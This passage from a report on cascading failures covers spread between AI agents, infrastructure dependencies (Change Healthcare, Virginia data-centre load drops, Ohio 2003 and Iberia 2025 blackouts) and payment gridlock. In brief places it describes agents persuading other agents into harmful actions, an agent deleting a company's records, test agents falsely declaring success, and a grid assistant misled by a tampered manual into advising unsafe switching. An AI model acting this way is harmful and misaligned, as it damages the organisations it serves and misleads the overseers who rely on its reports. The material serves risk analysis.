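Nagaraj and Lee treat persuasion as a second set of links and add its branching ratio to that of the shared credentials. A fleet with a ratio of 0.8 from credentials is below the threshold, but another 0.4 from persuasion raises the total to 1.2, which is enough for a failure to reach 31% of the agents. Splitting up the credentials would not prevent this unless the company also restricted which agents each agent could message.

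The two ratios can be added together only if a persuaded agent spreads the failure in both ways. If it can pass on the message but not the original compromise, the larger ratio determines the outcome. In the example, the larger ratio is 0.8, so the failure dies out. The paper suggests that spreading in both ways is more common where agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often a change to something that other agents will read.

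Exposing fewer agents to a shared fault also helps less when agents can persuade one another. Suppose a company limits the exposed share to 10%, but exposed agents can draw others into the same position with a branching ratio of 0.8. The exposed share then grows to about 28%, and the expected shortfall from irreversible deletions rises from about 0.04 to 0.09.

There is little evidence on how easily agents persuade one another. Nagaraj and Lee cite another of the trading tests, in which a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news. Although the instructions stated the odds in full, Hansen and Lee found that 25% of decisions were plain errors, such as buying on bad news, compared with none when the colours had their usual meanings. This shows that presentation can affect a decision, but a confusing colour is very different from a request by another agent. The experiment by Gu and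 colleagues, in which a doctored image spread from agent to agent, is more relevant.

### Invented numbers and random links

Nagaraj and Lee chose numbers they considered plausible and did not fit them to any record of incidents. The most important number, the probability of a shared fault, is also among the hardest to estimate. In the first example, the expected shortfall is 0.35 if the probability is 1% a month, 0.75 at 3% and 1.15 at 5%. A company would have trouble estimating the probability from experience, because three years without a shared fault would be unsurprising in all three cases. The chance of that is about 70% at 1% a month, 33% at 3% and 16% at 5%.

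Even a record of large failures might not show what caused them. If many agents fail in the same month, the totals could look the same whether the agents shared a fault, passed the failure from one to another, or imitated each other. Each cause calls for a different remedy. The paper suggests varying which agents can communicate and comparing the results. A large company could do this with its own agents, but it would be much harder to arrange across a whole market.

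The links in the model are random, so most agents have a similar number of them. Real systems have hubs, such as the maintainer's account from which ChainDrop spread. The model has a threshold with or without hubs, but hubs change where it is. Suppose agents have four links on average and a compromise crosses each with a probability of 20%. With random links, the branching ratio is 0.8. Now suppose that 5% of the agents have 23 links each and the rest have three. The average is still four. But a compromise that follows a random link reaches a hub 29% of the time, and the hub has 22 other links through which it can spread. The branching ratio is then 1.55, and a company that knew only its average number of links would wrongly believe it was below the threshold.

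These calculations also cover only the harm that agents do to the systems they manage, so the average loss per agent could be the same for a thousand photo-sharing sites as for a thousand hospital databases.

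## How software failures reach hospitals, transport and power

Hospitals, airlines and power companies use office software for records, staff rosters, bills and email, and much of it now runs on rented cloud servers. Separate control systems, known as operational technology, run the physical equipment, usually on their own network. In a waterworks, for example, small industrial computers read the pressure in the pipes and switch the pumps on and off, while an operator watches from a control room.

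A failure in office systems can stop a service even when the equipment still works. CrowdStrike's faulty file did not affect Delta Air Lines' aircraft in July 2024, but the airline's crew-assignment program could not keep up with the changes, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The US ground stop of November 2026 also began in a data network.

In May 2021, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They used ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut down the pipeline for about five days because it feared the attack would reach the control system. Panic buying then emptied many filling stations.

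### Four kinds of dependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted the connections between services into four kinds.

| Kind | What connects the services | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Each needs something material that the other supplies | A coal-fired power station and a railway |
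| Cyber | A service needs information that arrives over a computer network | Computers that control a power grid or direct railway wagons |
| Geographic | One local event can hit both | A power line and a fibre-optic cable under the same bridge |
| Logical | Any other mechanism, often a human decision | Cheap petrol, which fills the roads with holidaymakers |

Physical and cyber connections can carry a cascade from one service to the next. The bridge's failure is a common shock to both cables, because neither cable affects the other. Two hospitals that install the same faulty update also suffer a common shock, but they may be on different continents and no information passes between them, so their case doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds.

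Logical connections are the easiest to overlook. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, attribute them to human decisions and say that risk assessments rarely include them. A map of Colonial's pipes and cables would not have shown that its managers would shut down a working pipeline, or that drivers would react by filling their tanks.

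Penn State World Campus uses the scheme to teach students how to assess weaknesses in health care, where a cyber dependence on one company caused problems across the United States in 2024.

### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, carries messages between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. When a pharmacist fills a prescription, a company like Change passes a message to the patient's insurer, which normally replies within seconds with the amount it will pay. Change handled about 15 billion transactions a year.

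On 21 February 2024, criminals encrypted Change Healthcare's files with ransomware. They had entered nine days earlier with stolen credentials, through a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity. UnitedHealth cut Change's connections to stop the attack from spreading, which took Change's service down everywhere at once. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the attack had also locked Change's backups. No AI agent took part, but as at PocketOS, the backups were exposed to the same damage as the originals.

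Pharmacies could not find out what patients owed, so some patients paid the full price or left without their medicine. Hospitals kept treating patients but could not bill for much of the work. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, the American Hospital Association found that 94% had suffered financially and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. The association was lobbying for emergency funds at the time, and the worst-hit hospitals may have been more likely to reply, but neither fully explains figures this high. Two-thirds of the hospitals said that switching to one of Change's competitors was difficult.

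UnitedHealth had most pharmacy services working again by 7 March and its payment system by 15 March. It began to reconnect medical claims a few days later, but did not fully restore the claims service until November, about nine months after the attack. In the meantime, UnitedHealth lent health care providers about $9 billion interest-free. The US government advanced them about $3.3 billion more through Medicare, its insurance programme for older people.

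The damage passed from one company to an essential service without first spreading through a cloud platform. An agent with administrator credentials at such a company could plausibly cause a similar outage by accident. Loans kept the outage from becoming a collapse, because the hospitals mostly lacked cash and lenders outside the health system still had plenty of it.

### The Virginia data centres

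Data centres can disrupt the grid that powers them. Generators have to match demand from moment to moment. If a lot of demand disappears suddenly, the generators speed up, which raises the frequency of the current, and the voltage also rises. Large enough changes can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect.

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes the incident in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). Most faults on power lines are brief, so automatic equipment switches a faulty line off and then tries to reconnect it. This line was set for three attempts from each end. Because the fault was permanent, the line short-circuited six times in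 82 seconds. Each short circuit lasted less than 70 milliseconds but cut the nearby voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

Data centres have batteries that take over when the grid voltage dips, and many return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. Some in Virginia were set to switch to backup power after three dips within about a minute and stay there until someone reconnected them by hand. In one incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

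In total the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres. Frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage back to normal. Apart from the lightning device, the equipment worked as its owners had set it up. The loss came from two automatic responses, each sensible on its own, that nobody had designed to work together, as in the cloud failures that Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe.

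The same area lost about 1,500 MW of demand again in February 2025, and far more on 22 July 2026. The 2026 loss came in two waves, according to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states. A line failed at 7:56 am, and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand pushed up the voltage, and data centres using another 1,099 MW then switched as well. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, less than the sum of the waves, perhaps because some demand had already returned. PJM brought generation and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the standard allows 30.

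This event was a small cascade because the first wave of losses led to a second. Each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 MW more, well below the branching ratio of one at which a failure can keep growing. However, one event is a poor basis for an estimate, and the ratio could rise as data centres become a larger part of local demand. PJM already serves around 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026).

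Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied the same designs from site to site without coordinating them with the grid's own protection, so thousands of devices reacted the same way.

Regulators have moved from advice towards binding rules. In May 2026, NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) set out seven "essential actions" for grid companies, such as collecting data centres' protection settings and installing fault recorders. Companies face no penalty for ignoring them. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that NERC issued the alert because the drops in load happen within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond.

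In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. The draft standards passed their final industry ballot in October and would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first standards won't require data centres to stay connected through a brief dip, but PJM's proposal would require this from January 2027, with a year's grace for existing sites.

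Conventional automation caused all these drops in demand. An agent managing a data centre's workload might also cause one by stopping a very large computing job, but that is speculation.

### Why two linked networks can collapse suddenly

Communications equipment needs electricity, and grid operators need communications to control their substations. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published a mathematical model of this kind of mutual dependence in *Nature* in 2010. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a review with the same title, explains the main result. Two strongly linked networks collapse abruptly as their parts fail, whereas a single network shrinks gradually.

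In the model, each power station is paired with a device in the communications network, such as a router. If one fails, so does the other. Either also fails if it loses its connection to the largest surviving part of its own network.

Suppose seven power stations are numbered in order around a ring, and each depends on the router with the same number. Router 4 reaches the other routers only through router 1, and router 7 reaches them only through router 3.

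1. Station 1 fails. The other six are still connected, so a power network on its own would lose nothing more.
2. Router 1 has no power and fails, which cuts off router 4.
3. Station 4 fails without its router. The remaining stations are now in two groups, one with stations 2 and 3 and the other with stations 5, 6 and 7. The smaller group fails.

In the next round, routers 2 and 3 lose power, router 7 is cut off, and station 7 fails. Only stations 5 and 6 and their routers are left.

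In large random networks, let *p* be the share of nodes (stations or routers) that survive the initial failure, and *k* the average number of links per node. For a single network, the share *P* that still works at the end is the largest solution of

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))

For two networks that depend on each other completely, it is the largest solution of

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

The square appears because a node now needs a connection in both networks. With four links per node, the equations give these results.

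| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two linked networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

Increasing the initial damage from 38% to 39% destroys the part of the linked pair that would otherwise have survived. An operator who had seen only smaller failures would have had little warning.

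Real services seldom depend on each other completely. Many communications sites have generators, and some power stations can run without a data link. *Interdependent networks* (2010) shows that when fewer nodes depend on the other network, damage causes a gradual decline instead of a sudden collapse. With four links per node and the same initial damage in both networks, the decline is gradual when fewer than half the nodes are dependent.

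Geography may make this less reassuring. *Interdependent networks* treats links as random, whereas power lines and water pipes mostly join nearby places. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) instead modelled networks as square grids of 16 million nodes each, and found that any dependence between them made the collapse abrupt. A single grid fell apart when about 41% of its nodes failed, and a fully dependent pair when about 17% did.

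The models are best read as warnings about how a collapse could unfold. They represent connections but not the flow of electricity or water. They also assume that any isolated group fails immediately, though a town with its own generator may still have power. In the square grids, a node's partner can be anywhere, but a real pumping station usually gets its power from nearby.

More detailed simulations give less alarming results. Of 120,000 simulated failures of power lines in synthetic networks based on Phoenix, 89% caused no outage at any substation or in the water system, and 96% caused none in the water system.

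### Agents in control systems

There is little public evidence that agents directly control physical equipment. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe the main uses of AI in infrastructure as monitoring, predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and helping people make decisions. A narrower AI program, trained for the purpose, did control equipment directly in 2022, when it ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. But it could only adjust that column's valves, whereas an agent can search for credentials and run commands.

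Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn in *SoK* (2026) that infrastructure companies are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than they are learning to check it. Some staff also use public AI tools without approval, for example to troubleshoot a fault or write code, so official figures may miss some use. Code written with these tools could end up in a control system that no AI agent has permission to enter.

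An agent can also influence equipment through advice. Thapa and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a grid operator's AI assistant reads manuals and maintenance records, one of which an attacker has altered. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. The Amazon engineer who followed an AI tool's outdated advice made a similar mistake, though no attacker was involved. Darius and colleagues consider a hypothetical future smart grid where agents with more freedom trade electricity and might all buy or sell together. Their scenario is not evidence of what utilities do today.

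In December 2025, CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Britain and several other countries published voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise companies to ask first whether a task needs AI at all. They say that language models should not make safety decisions, that a person should stay responsible for those decisions, and that equipment should be able to fall back on a safe state or manual control if the AI fails. They also prefer designs in which a control system sends data to an AI service that has no standing access to the control system. A model could then spot a failing pump but could not switch it off.

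The European Union's binding AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in areas such as electricity, water or road traffic, as Sharma and Pursiainen explain. Such systems may run automatically, but people must be able to oversee them, and where relevant the systems must have built-in limits that they can't override. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, as *The National Law Review* reported that July.

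Sharma and Pursiainen propose varying the amount of human control with the task. An automatic system could balance a power grid within milliseconds, which is too fast for people. During routine operation, a person would monitor the system and could take over. Restoring service after a failure would need a person's approval for each important step, and in a crisis people would set the goals and limits. They argue that AI handles unfamiliar situations badly, but they admit that stress and too much information also impair human judgement. The weakest part of their proposal is probably approval during restoration, because a tired operator facing a long list of urgent requests may approve them without proper checks.

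### What slows the spread

Many office software failures don't reach equipment because the two run on separate networks. An agent that deletes a water company's billing records can't normally send a command to its pumps. The separation is often incomplete, because suppliers need remote access for maintenance and office managers want live data. It also didn't keep fuel flowing at Colonial Pipeline, because the company could not be sure that the separation had held.

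If a control system fails, people may still be able to work the equipment by hand. In December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers manually, and the power was back within about six hours. Manual operation requires trained staff and equipment that still has manual switches, and companies that automate to save money tend to reduce both.

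Hospitals can go back to paper when their computers fail, but they work more slowly. Ireland's health service shut down all its computer systems after a ransomware attack in May 2021. Its hospitals stayed open but cancelled many appointments, and they needed about four months to recover fully.

Stocks of fuel and other supplies keep a service running for a fixed time. A hospital with three days of generator fuel can run its equipment through a one-day blackout, but needs a delivery to get through five days. Deliveries depend on telephones, payments and electric pumps at the fuel depot, so a wide outage can prevent resupply while the hospital is using up its stock.

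Information is harder to store than goods. A pharmacy may have weeks of medicine on its shelves, but it can't store insurers' answers to claims it hasn't sent. The loss of Change Healthcare therefore disrupted pharmacies within hours, whereas a factory making the same medicines could have closed for days before patients noticed.

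## Cascading blackouts and what software shares with them

People who warn about cascades among AI agents often use blackouts as an example, as Hammond and colleagues do. Blackouts are among the best-understood cascades because grid companies record what their equipment does from second to second and governments investigate the worst failures. AI agents played no part in the two large blackouts described here, in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025. These blackouts are useful only as a comparison, which fits some software failures much better than others.

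### How one lost line overloads the others

A power line heats up as it carries more electricity. The heat makes the line expand and sag, and too much can damage it, so each line has a limit. An automatic device called a relay monitors the line's current and voltage. If the readings look dangerous, the relay trips the line, meaning it opens a switch to disconnect the line.

The customers at the other end still want the same power, so the tripped line's share moves to the remaining lines almost instantly. Operators mostly can't choose the route, because electricity divides among all available paths according to how strongly each resists the flow.

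Suppose three identical lines supply a city. Each carries 45 units of power and has a limit of 60. If one line trips, the other two have to carry 67.5 each. That exceeds their limit, so they trip too and the city loses power. If each line had been carrying 35, the other two would have had to carry only 52.5 each, and the city would have kept its power.

The highest safe load is 40 per line, because the two lines left after a failure can carry 120 between them. For *n* identical lines of capacity *C*, the limit is *C* × (*n* − 1)/*n* per line. At 45 per line, each line is only three-quarters full, but losing one would overload the other two.

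Grid operators try to stay below this load at all times. Their rule, the N-1 criterion, requires the grid to survive the loss of any one line or generator. But a loss uses up the margin. If two lines are left carrying 52.5 each, a second failure would put 105 on the last one, so the operators must quickly restore that margin.

If nothing else works, operators can disconnect some customers on purpose, which engineers call load shedding. In the 45-unit example, cutting 15 units as soon as the first line trips saves the other 120. After the second line trips, they would have to cut 75 units to save the remaining 60.

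### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a power company in northern Ohio, where a software failure had left the control room without alarms.

Operators can't watch thousands of readings at once, so they rely on a program that sounds an alarm when something important changes. At about 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while it was processing an event, and new readings piled up behind it. The company had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

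At 14:41 the server running the program failed. The system automatically moved the server's work, including the stalled program, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff restarted the first server at 15:08, saw that its programs were running and believed they had solved the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They didn't check with the operators, who could have told them that no alarms were arriving.

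Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing its main lines.

| Time | Line | Load compared with its emergency limit | Why it tripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% | Touched a tree |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% | Touched a tree |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton | 93% | Touched a tree |
| 16:05 | Sammis-Star | Above 120% | Overload |

The first three lines were within their limits but tripped because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath them. Each loss still pushed power onto the other lines, as in the three-line example. When the second line tripped, the load on the third rose from about 82% to 120% of its normal rating, though it stayed within its emergency rating. After the third loss, power shifted onto smaller lines, and about a dozen of them tripped too.

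Other people noticed signs of trouble before the operators did. A neighbouring power company phoned at 14:32 to say that one of the lines had briefly tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm and dismissed the report. A nuclear plant called three times about strange voltages. One operator suggested that it might be "somebody else's problem". The operators did not tell the computer staff that the system had stopped updating until 15:42. They discussed a complete restart but decided against it, partly because the operators would have had even less information during the restart.

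The regional organisation that was supposed to oversee FirstEnergy's grid couldn't compensate, because its own program for estimating the state of the grid produced no usable results for much of that time.

At 16:05:57 the relay on the Sammis-Star line measured a high current and a low voltage. A distant short circuit produces the same readings, so the relay tripped the line, as its designers intended. The actual cause was a severe overload. Relays with similar settings then tripped many of the next lines for the same reason, which made the failure spread faster and farther. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

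The Task Force calculated that the operators could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW that the blackout cut off. FirstEnergy had no system to disconnect demand automatically, and the operators saw no reason to do it by hand because they thought the grid was healthy.

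The cascade stopped partly because disturbances weaken as they travel. Areas to the south and west also had denser networks of high-voltage lines, which could absorb the surges. Other areas broke away as electrical islands, and those that could generate enough power for their own customers, including most of New England, kept their electricity. Some parts of the United States waited four days for electricity, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

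### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

In Ohio the surviving lines carried too much power. In the blackout of 28 April 2025, the problem was excessive voltage, which occurs more easily when lines carry little power.

Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Long, lightly loaded lines also supply it, so operators need enough fast-responding equipment to absorb it.

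Spain had too little of it in use that day. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, investigated for almost a year. In ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the results, the panel blames a combination of weaknesses.

In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage swung back and forth twice. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing Spain's exports, which also raised the voltage. The voltage had sometimes been low during the swings, so the Spanish operators had disconnected some of their shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and staff, who switched the reactors by hand, had no time to connect the rest.

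Solar and wind plants made the voltage less stable. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's report, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW from 12:32 onwards. They therefore absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose further.

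| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
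| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops carrying power, and the collapse is complete |

The collapse was complete 27 seconds after the first of these trips. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others. The three losses grew successively larger, as in a cascade with a branching ratio above one, although the voltage was already rising for other reasons.

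The plants disconnected to protect their own equipment, but some did so too early. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the Granada transformer tripped when the voltage on its grid side was 417.9 kilovolts, although Spain allowed up to 435. Elsewhere, some plants had protection that acted below the voltage the rules required, or without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Even correct settings left little margin above the allowed maximum, because the rules let plants disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Small rooftop solar systems also switched themselves off, and the grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

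The automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not prevent the blackout. Its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, when disconnecting customers restores the balance between supply and demand. This time the voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers may have raised it further by lightening the load on the lines. The panel also found in simulations that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. A lack of inertia had been a popular explanation for the blackout.

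### Starting a grid from nothing

Engineers can't simply switch a dead grid back on. A power station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any, and it normally gets this from the grid. A black start therefore begins with a plant that can start alone, using batteries or a small diesel generator. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this because they need little power to open their gates and let the water through.

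The first plant energises a line to a second plant, which can then start. Engineers reconnect customers in blocks, because reconnecting too many at once would overload the few generators running. This creates a small electrical island. Before joining two islands, engineers have to bring the alternating currents of both into step.

Borrowing power from a neighbour is usually easier. According to ENTSO-E's preliminary chronology (2025), Spain's line from France was live again at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco at 13:04. Portugal's only land neighbour, Spain, was also dark, so Portugal depended on two plants with black-start equipment. Both failed to start at first, but one succeeded at 16:11 and the other at 17:26, almost five hours after the collapse. A line from Spain sped up the restoration from 18:36.

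Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. Spain's took about fifteen and a half hours to restore, roughly 2,000 times as long as the 27-second collapse. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

Portugal's experience that afternoon shows why grid operators pay for plants that can start without outside power, even though decades may pass between black starts. But equipment that is rarely used may fail when it is needed. In Spain, attempts to rebuild the grid from local plants failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Telephone systems failed at some power plants and local distribution companies, and uncontrollable solar generation made the small islands of restored grid unstable. According to Power Magazine,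 the panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years, and at least 24 hours of communications that don't depend on public networks.

### Why very large blackouts are not freak events

Most blackouts are small, but large ones are more common than the frequency of small ones would suggest. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, analysed 15 years of North American blackouts and found that their sizes have a power-law tail. This means that, among large blackouts, each doubling in size divides the frequency by the same factor.

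Suppose that blackouts ten times as large are a tenth as common. For every 100 blackouts that affect 10,000 people each, there are ten that affect 100,000 and one that affects a million. Each group affects a million people in total, so a company that prevented all the small ones would remove only a third of the harm. If blackout sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 10,000 people affected, only about one blackout in 22,000 would affect more than 100,000, and one that affected a million would practically never happen.

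The researchers found the same pattern in a model of a sandpile. Falling grains make the pile steeper until it reaches a critical slope, where one more grain may move a few others or start a landslide. Each slide makes the pile less steep, and the falling grains then build it up again. Physicists call this self-organised criticality because the pile reaches the critical slope without anyone setting it.

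*Blackouts Ahead on Our Unruly Power Grids* (Fairley, 2013) describes a theory by Carreras, Newman and their colleague Ian Dobson, in which economic pressure builds up the load on a power grid as falling grains build up a sandpile. Companies want to get more out of the lines they have already paid for, so they accept higher and higher loads until a blackout resets the system.

In the three-line example, suppose each line carries 35 units and demand grows by 2% a year. The load on each line passes the safe limit of 40 in the seventh year. Nothing visible happens then, and the lines are still only two-thirds full. When a line eventually trips and the city goes dark, the company builds a fourth. That cuts the load to about 30 per line and raises the safe limit to 45, so it takes about 20 years for the load to pass the limit again.

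Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004), in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, simulated a grid in which demand grows, companies add generators, and engineers respond to failures. The simulated blackouts had a power-law tail similar to that of real blackouts. They were of two types, one of which involved the loss of many lines. Which type dominated depended partly on how close the grid was to one of two critical loads. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) review this research in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*.

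The theory is plausible, but the data don't prove it. Fifteen years of data include very few giant blackouts, so the far end of the tail is uncertain. Storms of very different sizes could also produce a similar pattern without any drift towards a critical load. The researchers concluded only that the data seem consistent with the theory. The practical warning is better supported than the theory, because a heavy tail means that a long record of small failures is poor evidence that a large one can't happen.

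Software companies face similar pressure, so many run their systems in the vulnerable state that Huang and colleagues describe. Public records of small outages are too sparse to show whether the sizes of software outages also follow a power law.

### What software and power grids have in common

Power grids and software systems are both tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part affects others before anyone can intervene. People had an hour to act in Ohio, but only seconds in Spain and about half a minute in the retry-storm example. A large metastable failure can also resemble a cascade of overloaded lines, since each server that drops out shifts its load to the rest. Shedding load early helps in both cases and does far less damage than shedding it late.

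In both power grids and software, automatic protection can spread a fault. The relays in Ohio, the overvoltage protection in Spain and the data centres that left the Virginia grid were each set to protect one piece of equipment or one site. Cloud platforms have similar protections, such as the health checks and the traffic safeguard that made the AWS outage of October 2025 worse. An agent told to keep one company's service running would be in much the same position as a relay, because it would have good information about that service but little about the platform the service shares with others.

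Operators may also lose their monitoring or repair tools just when they need them. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms, and AWS's engineers temporarily lost some of their repair tools. FirstEnergy's computer staff then assumed the alarm system was working because the server was running. The agents in *Incident-Arena* that declared success too early made a similar mistake.

After the alarms stopped in Ohio, the rest of FirstEnergy's system kept collecting mostly valid readings. An agent that checked those readings directly might have noticed the first lost line within minutes, but one that waited for alarms would have known no more than the operators did.

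### Where the comparison fails

Power flow obeys physical laws, so engineers can calculate in advance what the loss of a line will do. In 2003, grid companies in eastern North America shared a model with more than 55,000 lines and transformers and over 6,000 generators. FirstEnergy had a program that could test the effect of losing each important line, but its staff didn't use it on the afternoon of the blackout.

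A grid company that wants to predict a cascade knows which equations to use, but no equation shows which programs will fail when a database disappears. That depends on code, settings and contracts with suppliers, and it can change with every update. Many companies have no complete map of these dependencies, and a supplier may not disclose which other suppliers it relies on. Grids can have similar gaps, since Spain's operators had no map of the rooftop solar systems.

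Distance also protects a grid, but not software. The surges of 2003 weakened as they travelled, and the 2025 blackout caused no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe, apart from a small area of France. CrowdStrike's file had the same effect on a computer however far away it was.

This is because software can be copied exactly, and every copy has the same flaws. A tree disables one line, while a faulty update can crash millions of computers in the same hour. Exact copying also makes recovery faster. A company can often replace a failed server with an identical one within minutes, whereas a large transformer may take more than a year to replace. Some grid equipment is also configured alike. Many of the relays that tripped in 2003 had similar settings, and the expert panel found that some Spanish generators seemed to be using their manufacturers' default settings. That made these events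 partly common shocks, though on a much smaller scale than the CrowdStrike outage.

The comparison with blackouts is weakest when software deletes data. A relay disconnects a line to keep it from being damaged, so the equipment is usually intact when the blackout ends. Restoring the grid is slow because engineers have to reconnect thousands of working parts in the right order. Customers also don't need to recover the electricity they missed, because later supply is just as good.

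A tripped power line is a poor analogy for a deleted database. PocketOS's customers needed their own reservations back, and new computing capacity could not have supplied them. We can therefore learn a good deal from the blackouts of 2003 and 2025 about how fast an overload can spread and how long a restart can take, but very little about how a society would cope if many organisations lost their records at once.

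## Payment systems and how one bank's software failure drains the others

A bank whose software fails can harm other banks by holding on to money they were waiting for, whereas a failed power line shifts its load to other lines and may overload them. The evidence here comes from ordinary software faults, a cyberattack and simulations. AI agents caused none of the bank and trading failures described.

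### Why banks wait for one another's money

Large payments between banks usually pass through accounts the banks hold at a central bank, such as the Federal Reserve in the United States. The central bank subtracts the amount from the sender's account and adds it to the receiver's. Banks call the money in these accounts reserves. Payments through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, are final, so the sender can't take them back.

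*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) reports that Fedwire moved about $2.8 trillion on an average day in 2018, while banks held roughly $2 trillion in reserves. Each dollar of reserves therefore changed hands about 1.4 times a day on average. Before the 2008 financial crisis, when reserves were much smaller, this rate was about a hundred times as high. A bank short of reserves often delays its own payments until other banks' payments arrive.

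Suppose three banks owe money in a circle. Bank A owes B 100, B owes C 100, and C owes A 100. Each starts the day with 20 in cash and pays what it can as money arrives. On a normal day, A pays B 20, B adds its own 20 and pays C 40, and C adds its own 20 and pays A 60. The money keeps circulating until the banks have settled all 300 of debt with only 60 in cash. Each ends the day with the 20 it started with.

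Now suppose a software fault leaves A able to receive payments but not to send them.

| Step | A holds | B holds | C holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B pays C 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| C pays A 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

A now holds all 60, and the other banks have to stop with 240 of the 300 still unpaid. None of them has lost anything yet. B has run out of cash, but A still owes it 100, which is more than the 80 that B still owes C.

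The central bank can solve this by lending B 80. B then pays C in full, and C pays A in full and keeps 20. When A's software works again, A pays B its 100 and B repays the loan. Larger reserves would also help. If B had started with 100, it could have paid C from its own account, and A's failure would not have affected C.

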